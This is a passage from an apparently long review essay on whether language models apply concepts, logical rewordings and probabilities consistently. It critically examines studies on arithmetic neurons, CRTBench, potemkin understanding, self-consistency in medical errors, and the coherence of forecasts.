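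If a model has many shortcuts, it might have different ones for each way of presenting a problem, just as it can store a fact separately in each direction. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested this with the same calculations in three forms: symbols, word problems and Python code. Accuracy varied widely between forms. Llama-3-8B solved 75% of multiplications in symbols, 65% in words and 97% in code. But much of the calculation in all three forms relied on a common set of neurons.

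For calculations that the model got right in one form and wrong in another, Naganna and colleagues then copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the multiplications. Copying the activity of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from the state of shared machinery, not from separate machinery for each form.

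The experiment more firmly supports a narrower conclusion, that all three forms share the last stage of the calculation. The copying took place in the later layers, where the network's state already contains the answer, so it may only have transferred a finished result to the failed run. That would not show that the forms share the earlier stages. By the researchers' own classification, only 31% of the shared neurons on average followed exactly the same kinds of pattern in all three forms. Even so, the result is a reason not to read too much into inconsistency, since two conflicting answers to the same calculation do not have to come from two separate pieces of knowledge.

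*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers still have no unified account of how models do arithmetic. Some studies find heuristics, and others find digit-by-digit pathways. These findings may be compatible. Most of the evidence for heuristics comes from short sums that a model completes in a single step, while a 75-digit answer takes at least 25 steps to write. A model could use heuristics within each step but apply them in much the same way at every step, which would fit the evenly spread carry errors that Bie and colleagues found. Sun and colleagues' results are evidence against a single method for all lengths, because the parts of Gemma-2-2b that mattered changed with the lengths of the two numbers.

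### Restating a question by logical rules

Logic also has rules for turning one question into another with the same answer. For example, "If it is raining, the ground is wet" is equivalent to its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, it is not raining." *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) introduces CRTBench, a benchmark built from such rules. It has 350 families of questions, each made up of a base question and four reformulations. The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

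In one base question, the model must say whether the ground is wet, given that it is raining and that if it is raining then the ground is wet. The contrapositive version restates the if-then premise. Double negation changes the question to "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" Negation flipping changes it to "Is the ground not wet?", which makes the right answer no. A light rewording ("Is the ground made wet?"), which Gu and Chen label passive voice, serves as a control. Some families use De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (A or B)" into "not A and not B", or equivalent statements with the quantifiers "all", "some" and "none".

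| % | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, reasoning | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base question right | 98.9 | 96.0 | 98.9 | 92.9 | 98.6 |
| All five questions right (joint accuracy) | 60.3 | 85.4 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 96.9 |
| Contrapositive | 72.4 | 94.5 | 93.8 | 93.4 | 98.6 |
| Double negation | 84.6 | 92.3 | 93.1 | 95.4 | 98.0 |
| Negation flip | 94.6 | 94.0 | 98.6 | 92.3 | 99.1 |
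| Light rewording | 98.7 | 98.0 | 98.7 | 99.0 | 99.7 |
| Quantifier rewrite | 90.0 | 70.0 | 91.7 | 78.3 | 90.0 |

GPT-5.4-mini got almost every base question right, but its joint accuracy, the share of families in which it got all five versions right, was only 60.3%. Most of the loss comes from contrapositives and double negations. If its failures on these two were independent, they alone would reduce joint accuracy to about 65%. The joint accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, was nearly as high as its accuracy on the base questions. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were in between, with joint accuracies of 86.9% and 89.4%.

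Gu and Chen call the joint score "family consistency" and say that a model with a low score contradicts itself. But a family passes only if all five answers match the key, so a model would also fail if it gave five wrong answers that were consistent with each other, or if it got one version wrong because it was harder. The reformulations are not equally hard. In the base question about rain, the conclusion follows in one step. In the contrapositive version, the model has to reason that if the ground were not wet it would not be raining, and then use the fact that it is raining. "Cannot be determined" would be a wrong answer there, but it would show a missed inference more than a contradiction about whether the ground is wet.

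Stacked negations raise a different problem because they are hard for both people and models to read. One question in the benchmark puts three negations before the statement that cats are mammals, so the correct answer is no. A model that miscounts the negations answers a different question from the one asked. This error matters to anyone relying on the answer, but it can occur even if the model correctly classifies cats as mammals. Even a single negation can be ambiguous in everyday English, where "no" in reply to "Is the ground not wet?" can mean that the ground isn't wet.

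A separate score for agreement would help to distinguish these cases, and the figures for individual reformulations may already be one. Gu and Chen define them as the share of families in which a model answers both the base question and the reformulation correctly, but some of GPT-5.4's figures are too high for that definition. With reasoning on, it answered at least 38 of the 350 double negations incorrectly, so its score could be at most 89.1%, but the paper reports 95.4%. The figures are compatible with a count of how often the two answers are consistent with each other, whether or not they are correct. If that is what they measure, GPT-5.4-mini's 72.4% on contrapositives means that its answers to the contrapositive and the base question conflicted in more than a quarter of cases.

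Prompting GPT-5.4-mini to think step by step raised its joint accuracy by only 1.4 points, while switching on its built-in reasoning raised it by 25 points. The model can therefore handle the rewordings when it has been trained to use the extra steps well.

### When "cannot be determined" counts as an error

The larger GPT-5.4 had a joint accuracy of 86.6% both with and without reasoning because large changes in individual categories cancelled out. With reasoning, joint accuracy rose from 50% to 94% on nested negations, from 84% to 98% on conditional fallacies and from 86% to 100% on simple if-then arguments, but fell from 92% to 20% on quantifiers.

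That fall came entirely from the answer "cannot be determined". GPT-5.4 gave it to 5 of the 250 quantifier questions without reasoning and to 119 with reasoning. All 119 were wrong according to the answer key. Its other answers in the category were all correct, so it never mistook a true conclusion for a false one. Gu and Chen describe the problem as excessive caution about valid inferences with "all" and "some".

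Whether the caution was a mistake depends on which logical convention applies. In traditional logic, "All trespassers were fined" implies "Some trespassers were fined." In modern logic it doesn't, because if there were no trespassers, the first statement is true and the second is false. A model that follows the modern convention should answer "cannot be determined" unless the question establishes that the class has members. If the benchmark's answer key relies on an unstated assumption that classes have members, some of the 119 answers would be defensible. Gu and Chen print no example from the quantifier category, so readers can't tell from their paper whether the caution was a mistake.

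However, the convention can't explain all of GPT-5.4's behaviour. The model answered "cannot be determined" to 24 of the 50 base questions, 38 double negations, 26 negation flips and 26 quantifier rewrites, but to only 5 of the 50 contrapositives. At least 35 of the 40 families it failed must therefore contain both a definite answer and a "cannot be determined". Equivalent questions should have the same answer under either convention, so the model was inconsistent in those families whichever convention the answer key uses, unless the contrapositive versions added the information that the class has members.

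Without the quantifier questions, reasoning raises GPT-5.4's joint accuracy from 85.7% to 97.7%. Whether reasoning made the model more reliable at logic or had no effect therefore depends on 50 of the 350 families and on an answer key that needs checking.

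## Can a model define a concept correctly and still misapply it?

A model can define a concept correctly and still misapply it, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku described the schoolbook method of addition after adding two numbers in a different way. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and it did so correctly. When they asked it to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme. When they asked whether the words rhymed, it seemed to recognise that they didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no person would give this combination of answers. They call it "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

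### Why an exam is better evidence about a person

An exam contains only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject. According to Mancoridis and colleagues, it is still good evidence of a person's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in a few systematic ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question can reveal the mistake.

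In their notation, X is the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that gives each string a 1 (valid) or a 0 (invalid), and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings in X such that, for every f in F_h,

if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*.

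A person who gets every keystone question right must have the correct interpretation of the concept, f*. A language model's interpretation, f, comes from a different set, F_l. The model has potemkin understanding if f matches f* on every question in the keystone set S but differs from f* on other strings. Each string the model gets wrong is called a "potemkin".

Suppose the only way people misunderstood haikus was to think the syllable pattern was 5-8-5. One correct haiku would then be a keystone set, because any person who accepted it would have to know the 5-7-5 rule. A model that checked only the first three lines of a poem would also accept that haiku, but it would wrongly accept a ten-line poem that began with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables.

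Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are valid tests for models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do (F_l = F_h). This condition is sufficient but not necessary. A model could misunderstand concepts in ways that no person does, and keystones would still be valid tests if their questions also caught those misunderstandings. Their validity depends on whether models that pass them still fail elsewhere, which experiments can measure.

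The definition is also very strict, because a single wrong answer is enough to make f differ from f*. A person who defined a haiku correctly and then miscounted the syllables in one line would fit it too. The definition also treats each model as having one fixed interpretation, although answers often vary when researchers repeat a question. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, adds that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. These objections leave open the weaker claim that a correct definition may predict correct use less well in models than in people. Testing that claim requires measuring how well definitions predict use in both groups.

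Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency*, measured how well a model's answers about background knowledge predict its answer to a related question, such as whether mountains are tall. Larger models' answers were more predictable, but popular models did not necessarily score highly.

### Thirty-two concepts in three fields

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, to define 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They marked the definitions themselves and judged 94.2% correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they tested whether it could use the concept in three ways.

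In the classification task, the model had to say whether an example was an instance of the concept. In the generation task, it had to produce an instance that met extra conditions, such as a slant rhyme about friendship that included a particular word. In the editing task, it had to change an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance. The overall failure rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing.

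The models misclassified about 28% of the examples. The reported rate is 0.55 because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on this task so that 1 would correspond to guessing, which gets half of the yes/no questions right. The LessWrong critique mistakenly halves the rates for generation and editing as well. Each model gave one response per concept in the generation task, so its rate for the 12 literary techniques should be a whole number of twelfths. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.42 is five twelfths. If that figure had been doubled, the model would have failed two and a half times, which is impossible.

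The rates differ widely between fields. The table's rows for the three fields are simple averages of the seven models' figures, and the last row gives the published overall rates.

| Field | Classification, as published | Classification, share wrong | Generation, share wrong | Editing, share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 0.55 | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 0.42 | 21% | 71% | 42% |
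| Psychological biases | 0.69 | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| All | 0.55 | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The models did worst at generating examples in game theory, perhaps largely because of the extra conditions. One task required a game with a three-by-three payoff table, sometimes with no repeated numbers, and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse). Someone could know what Pareto optimality is and still fail to build such a table on the first attempt.

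Psychological biases show the opposite pattern. Models usually wrote examples of a bias successfully, but they disagreed with the answer key about a third of the time when classifying posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists set the key by majority vote on each post. Whether an anonymous writer shows "naive cynicism" is partly a judgement, so some of these disagreements may not be errors.

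Mancoridis and colleagues did not test a group of people who could define the same concepts, which would have shown how hard the tasks were. Instead, they judged qualitatively that people who understood the concepts would not fail in the same ways, and printed selected examples. Some of these failures, like the missing rhymes, are hard to imagine from a person who had just explained the rhyme scheme. But the examples do not establish how often people would fail the harder tasks.

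One could also object that a single definition is too short an exam. Mancoridis and colleagues responded with a simulation in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly to pass. Longer exams improved the models' later results only modestly. But the later test was severe, because it required right answers to ten more questions. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each one correctly would pass only 35% of the time.

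### Models as judges of their own examples

A model that failed these tasks might have a coherent but mistaken idea of a concept, or it might apply conflicting ideas on different occasions. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own text and asked whether the text was an instance. This check needs no answer key. It also detects a model that always says yes, because half of the right answers are no.

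The incoherence score is twice the share of cases in which the model's judgement conflicted with what it had set out to write. Overall scores ranged from 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini (conflicts in about 1.5% of cases) to 0.64 for GPT-4o (32%). On game theory alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, slightly worse than guessing.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect incoherent concepts as well as mistaken ones. This conclusion fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet better than DeepSeek-R1, which contradicted itself in only about 2% of cases but failed 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks. Incoherence can hardly explain most of those failures, but the extra conditions and stable misunderstandings could each explain some.

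Judging an answer can also be harder than producing one. *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that models were worse at judging answers to trivia questions than at answering the questions. So when a model rejects its own example, the example may be correct and only the judgement wrong.

### Does the "lower bound" hold?

Mancoridis and colleagues also devised an automatic test that could cover any subject. They took questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, and kept those that a model answered correctly. For each one, the model wrote five new questions about the same concept, answered them, and graded its answers in separate queries. They counted a failure whenever the model marked one of its own answers wrong.

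When a model rejects its own answer, it has made a mistake either way. If the answer was wrong, the model erred in answering, and if the answer was right, it erred in grading. In an example from Mancoridis and colleagues, Claude asks how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answers that they are third cousins, then rejects that answer when grading it. This method doesn't count wrong answers that the model marks as right, so Mancoridis and colleagues call their average rate of 0.62 a lower bound.

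However, this rate was also doubled, from the 31% of cases in which the grade differed from the expected one. Doubling is a reasonable way to compare a model with random grading, but the argument only supports a minimum of 31%, since that is how often something demonstrably went wrong.

The true rate of misunderstanding could be lower than even 31%. A model could score well by approving every answer, so Mancoridis and colleagues also told it to introduce a subtle error into each answer and expected it to mark the altered version wrong. If it marks the altered version right, it may have overlooked the error or failed to insert one. The grading instructions also required completely correct reasoning, so a right answer with a minor flaw in its explanation could count as a failure. A person who understood the concept could make any of these mistakes.

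The altered answers might also explain a puzzle in the LessWrong critique. Reasoning models contradicted themselves less than other models when judging their own examples, but did not fail less often on the automatic test. For o3-mini, the two scores were 0.03 and 0.66. Recognising one's own plain example of a haiku is easier than finding a subtle error in a worked answer, so a model could do very well on the first task and badly on the second. Separate figures for original and altered answers would show whether this explains the gap.

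### A model's own words and intermediate steps

*Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model could predict what it would write. The researchers gave each model the start of a text and five continuations of a few words each: its own, three from other models, and the one in the original text. The smaller GPT-3 models chose their own continuation about as often as chance (20%). The largest, davinci-003, did so 26% to 31% of the time on Wikipedia passages and 30% to 37% on everyday dialogue. GPT-4 reached 59.9% on the dialogue.

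Failing this test is weak evidence that a model misunderstands anything in the text, because passing also requires the model to know its own habits, and several of the continuations could be equally sensible.

Chen and colleagues' other test comes closer to testing the use of a rule. If a model answers 6 to 2 × 3, it should give the same result for (2 × 3) + (6/2) as for 6 + (6/2). They generated nested sums with numbers up to 999, replaced one part of each with the model's own answer to that part, and compared the two final results. They counted a case as consistent only if the answer to the part was right and the final results matched. Even davinci-003 and GPT-4 were consistent less than half the time on these sums. When translating questions about US geography into a formal query language, they were consistent less than 65% of the time.

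In about 90% of the inconsistent arithmetic cases, the model got the smaller part right but gave different final results before and after that part was replaced with its value. Replacing 2 × 3 with 6 also makes a calculation shorter and easier, though, so a model that makes random slips in long calculations would often fail this consistency check. Consistency rose roughly in line with accuracy across the models, which is what we would expect if slips were a large part of the problem.

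### The same idea with newer models

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) adapted the potemkin tests to the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. In these puzzles, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, on 400 puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to write a program for the rule, tell valid pairs of grids from invalid ones, make a new valid pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

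The models solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five other tests on only 21% to 58%. They also ranked differently on the two measures. Kimi K2.5 solved the fewest puzzles (63.4%) but passed all five tests on 38.6%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which solved nearly 88%. Both models passed all five tests much more often than they would have if their failures on the tests were independent, so failures cluster on particular puzzles.

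Some of the drop is noise. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which it had passed all five tests and compared two ways of using five more attempts. One attempt at each of the five tests exposed a failure 25.5% of the time, while five attempts at the same test exposed one 20.2% of the time. Varying the test therefore found somewhat more failures than repeating it, but repetition alone would have found most of them. When the researchers left out the test of making a new pair, the two rates were almost equal (15.0% and 14.4%).

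Beger and colleagues then looked at cases where a model had written a program that worked on all of a puzzle's original examples. When the model made a mistake on another test of the same puzzle, its answer agreed with its own program only 21.1% of the time. They take this as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly, but the figure is low largely because of how they selected the cases. A program that follows the puzzle's rule has to disagree with an answer that breaks it. The 21.1% that agreed probably involve programs that fit the original examples but differ from the intended rule elsewhere.

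The mistakes are still evidence of unreliable use. However, each test took place in a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again from the coloured grids and could not consult the program it had written. A contradiction could mean that it worked out the rule correctly once and incorrectly the next time. The rhyme scheme was different because the model had learned it in training and did not need to infer it from examples.

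### When models that agree with themselves make more mistakes

Software increasingly relies on a model to check its own work, as when a coding agent writes a change and then reviews it. The review is hard to interpret if the model applies a concept one way when writing and another way when judging. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured how consistently ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, applied concepts across these two tasks. They drew 491 concepts from questions in five benchmarks and devised 12 tests. In each test, a model followed an instruction to produce something and then judged whether the result met the instruction.

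In one test, the model had to change a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answer the changed question. In others, it gave a correct answer with deliberately faulty or incomplete reasoning, or listed properties of a concept, and then assessed what it had written. With p as the observed rate of agreement and p₀ as the rate expected by chance, the score is

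(p − p₀)/(1 − p₀),

so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On average the models scored 0.89 when judging their own valid examples of a concept and 0.67 for invalid ones. For deliberately incomplete reasoning, the average was −0.08, slightly worse than chance.

For yes/no questions, this score equals 1 minus the incoherence score in the 2025 paper. The average of 0.89 and 0.67 is 0.78, which is equivalent to the 2025 average incoherence of 0.22, so the newer group of models did no better overall. The comparison is loose because the concepts changed and the new prompts asked for non-textbook examples. GPT-4o had the worst incoherence score in 2025 but came close to perfect agreement on several of the new tests, which suggests that scores depend heavily on test details.

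The new tests also have a weakness that the earlier one avoided. In all ten yes/no tests, "yes" counts as agreement, even when the question is whether the reasoning is wrong or the example invalid, so a model that always said yes would score 1 on all ten. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not separated consistency from a tendency to say yes.

They then compared agreement with a record of 215 mistakes that AI models had made in medical conversations and that clinicians had confirmed. One was a failure to follow up properly on a patient's fainting episode. For each model and each of 49 medical concepts, such as chest pain or triage, they calculated the share of the related mistakes that the model repeated. They had to leave out Gemini 3 Pro, which its maker had withdrawn, so this part covers nine models. Their statistical model was

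log(Y/(1 − Y)) = β₀ + β₁A + β₂C,

where Y is the expected share of mistakes repeated, A is the model's accuracy on medical exam questions about the concept, and C is its agreement score.

Models with higher accuracy repeated fewer mistakes, but those with higher agreement repeated more. The estimated coefficient on agreement, β₂, was 1.116 (p = 0.036). At that estimate, a one-standard-deviation rise in agreement (0.21) would increase the odds of repeating a mistake by about 26%, so a model that repeated half of the mistakes would instead repeat about 56%. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this the "consistency dilemma" because developers want models that agree with themselves, yet those models were more prone to known errors.

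The pattern holds only between models. When Mancoridis and Hitzig allowed each model its own baseline, the estimate fell to 0.147 and was no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.66). A given model was not detectably more likely to repeat mistakes about the concepts it was most consistent on, as one would expect if consistency itself led to mistakes. The nine models can differ in many other ways, including training, age and how readily they say yes, and any of these could affect both scores. The study therefore gives no reason to think that making a model more consistent would make it more dangerous.

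The link also became much weaker when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out the test of incomplete reasoning. They suggest that this test is connected with medical advice that is broadly right but omits a warning or a necessary next step. But a model passes the test by saying that its reasoning is incomplete, and it is hard to see why noticing such gaps would lead a model to leave more of them in its advice. A general tendency to say yes would raise its score even if it noticed no gaps.

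The study does show that agreement was a poor guide to safety among these models. Choosing the most self-consistent one for medical advice would have given no assurance of avoiding the mistakes in the record. *Too Consistent to Detect*, by Tan, Sun and colleagues, reports a related problem: errors that vary between attempts become much rarer as models get larger, but errors that a model repeats every time do not. A reviewer can find the varying errors by asking again, but needs an outside source to find the repeated ones.

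## Are a model's probabilities coherent, and does coherence go with accuracy?

A language model's probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. One of these laws is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one. If a model gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning an election and a 50% chance of not winning, it breaks this law because the two add up to 110%. For language models, this law is the nearest counterpart to the fixed mass of dry air in a weather forecast. It is exact, and anyone can apply it before the outcome is known.

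### What a Dutch book measures

Suppose a model's probabilities are used as fair prices for bets that pay 1 if they win, and the model assigns 0.60 to an event and 0.50 to its opposite. A trader could sell the model both bets for 1.10 and pay out only 1, because exactly one bet must win, for a sure profit of 0.10. If the prices added up to 0.90, the trader could make the same profit by buying both. A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is called a Dutch book. Prices are safe from Dutch books exactly when they obey the laws of probability, a result that goes back to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s.

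Incoherent probabilities are also less accurate than they could be. Forecasters often score a probability by its squared distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Prices of 0.60 for an event and 0.50 for its not happening have a total squared error of 0.41 if it happens and 0.61 if it doesn't. The nearest coherent pair, 0.55 and 0.45, lowers those totals to 0.405 and 0.605. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends an older proof that moving a set of incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent set lowers the total squared error in every possible outcome. But the guaranteed improvement can be tiny, as in this example, where it is 0.005.

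### Forecasts of events still to come

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 questions about the future. They scored each violation of a probability rule from 0 to 1 and called anything above 0.2 strong. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. GPT-3.5-turbo strongly violated it in 52.6% of pairs, and GPT-4 in 10.9%. GPT-4 did little better than GPT-3.5-turbo on Bayes' rule, under which p(A) × p(B given A) must equal p(B) × p(A given B). It strongly violated that rule in 58.8% of cases, compared with 68.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated checks may keep exposing errors as models improve. However, part of the contrast between the two rules comes from the scoring. They took the square root of the discrepancy in Bayes' rule, so a gap above 0.04 counted as strong, compared with 0.2 for opposites.

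They then told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations on opposites fell to 2.9%, but those on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and those on Bayes' rule from 58.8% to 68.6%. The samples were small enough that chance could explain both rises, but there was no sign that reducing one kind of incoherence reduced the others.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked whether coherent forecasters are also accurate. They took questions from prediction websites and wrote others from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. They used these to build groups of related questions for ten consistency checks.

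To score a group, they imagined a trader betting against the model in a market where prices move with each bet. The score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. For an event and its opposite, with probabilities p and q, it is

V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)),

which is zero when p + q = 1. For 0.60 and 0.50, V is about 0.01, which the trader earns by moving the prices to about 0.55 and 0.45. Paleka and colleagues counted any group that scored at least this much as a failure. The prices 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of one by 0.10, but their V is 0.057. Confusing a 1% chance with an 11% chance is a worse mistake than confusing 50% with 60%, and this measure reflects that.

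The Brier score, the average squared error of a forecaster's probabilities, was the measure of accuracy. The table gives the correlation between incoherence and this error across forecasters built on eight models. A positive figure means less coherent forecasters tended to make larger errors. The last column shows how often o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, failed each check on the two sets of questions.

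| Check | Rule | Correlation, prediction sites | Correlation, news | o1-mini failures, sites / news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% / 52% |
| Rewording | p(A) = p(A reworded) | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% / 53% |
| Consequence | p(A) ≤ p(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% / 18% |
| And | p(A and B) within the limits set by p(A) and p(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% / 23% |
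| Or | p(A or B) within the limits set by p(A) and p(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% / 48% |
| And plus or | p(A) + p(B) = p(A or B) + p(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% / 57% |
| But | p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% / 63% |
| Conditional | p(A) × p(B given A) = p(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% / 66% |
| Two conditionals | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% / 54% |
| Expected evidence | p(A) = p(A given B) p(B) + p(A given not B) p(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% / 45% |
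| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 | – |

Overall, more coherent forecasters were more accurate, but the strength of the link depended heavily on the check, and also on the measure. On the news questions, forecasters that broke the negation rule more often were, if anything, slightly more accurate. For expected evidence on the prediction-site questions, the correlation was 0.20 under the first measure and 0.77 under a second, which is based on how far the answers deviate from what random sampling would produce.

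A forecaster that answers 50% to everything helps explain the pattern. It passes seven of the ten checks, including negation, rewording and expected evidence, so its lack of knowledge doesn't count against it on those seven. It fails both conditional checks, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5, and it fails the "but" check. On the news questions, these three checks had the highest correlations with error. On the prediction-site questions, the conditional checks again had the highest correlations, although the "but" check correlated poorly with error.

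More capable models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate, so general ability may explain most of the link. Paleka and colleagues report that models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, correlated with their forecasting errors at 0.55 on the prediction-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The correlations for overall incoherence were slightly higher by their first measure, at 0.62 and 0.49, and clearly higher by their second, at 0.85 and 0.66. There were too few forecasters for any of these differences to be secure.

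To test whether more coherence would bring more accuracy, they built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions, finds the consistent probabilities the trader would move to, and returns the new probability for the original question. Its forecasts became more coherent on the rules used to correct them, but not reliably more coherent on other rules or more accurate. This doesn't contradict the proof about squared error, which covers the total over all the related questions. If the event happens, lowering its probability from 0.60 to 0.55 makes that forecast worse, but the total error still falls because the forecast for the opposite outcome improves by more.

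### Probabilities that depend on a hidden cause

The expected-evidence rule is a simple case of the law of total probability, a rule for averaging over possibilities that one can't observe. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven leading models follow this law. The law matters for designs such as LawZero's Scientist AI, which would reach some of its answers by averaging over possible explanations.

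In one problem, three news sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the model sees how often each source has been right before. These records imply a 25.8% chance that one of the sources, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless, so the overall chance is

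0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, then tested whether the model's direct answer about the plant matched the figure its other answers implied. Potash measured the gap in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

Part of any gap is noise, so Potash asked some of the problems in three wordings and estimated how much of the gap remained after allowing for variation between wordings. This estimate is the persistent gap in the table. It can exceed the average gap because it is a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large gaps.

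| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Average error of direct answer | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.73 | 4,400 |
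| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.50 | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly coherent, with direct answers that differed from the implied ones by less than 2 percentage points on average. All seven models passed simpler checks, such as giving the possible hidden causes probabilities that add up to one. The large gaps appeared in problems where a claim combined several facts and the evidence was given in words like "usually". Claude Haiku 5.5 had an average gap of 0.80 on these problems, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had one of 0.64.

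GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but Potash attributes GLM's mostly to unstable answers and Gemini's to a real conflict between its judgements. If that is right, averaging several answers would shrink GLM's gap more than Gemini's. But the intervals for the two models' persistent gaps overlap a good deal, so the difference between them is uncertain.

Longer reasoning didn't go with more coherence. The two most coherent models reasoned least, and when one model reasoned longer about one wording of a question than another, its gap was no smaller.

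Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. When the gap exceeded 0.5, the average error was two to five times as large as when it was below 0.1. This result is more encouraging than Paleka and colleagues' result for the same law, but they asked whether a coherent forecaster is more accurate than an incoherent one, while Potash asked which of a single model's answers to distrust.

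Part of the correlation is guaranteed, as Potash points out, because if two estimates of the same number are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. The mix of problems probably adds to the correlation. Errors in the direct answers averaged 0.09 on problems that stated every number and 0.69 on problems that used only words, and gaps were also larger on the verbal problems. Combining the two kinds would produce some correlation even if gaps and errors were unrelated within each kind. Some of the "error" on verbal problems is also only disagreement about what number "usually" stands for.

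A large gap also doesn't show which answer to change. The direct answer was usually less accurate for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the implied answer was usually less accurate for Claude Haiku 5.5. Across all problems, no model's implied answer was closer to the truth more than half the time.

In one case the check located the mistake. A table listed batteries from two production lines, and the question was how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, whichever line it came from. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 0.6735, the share of slowly charged batteries in the table that had kept their capacity. That figure is too high because most of the slowly charged batteries came from the line whose batteries kept their capacity more often when charged slowly. Every other probability DeepSeek gave for this question was right, and together they implied the correct answer of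 0.605.

### When one model has two sets of probabilities

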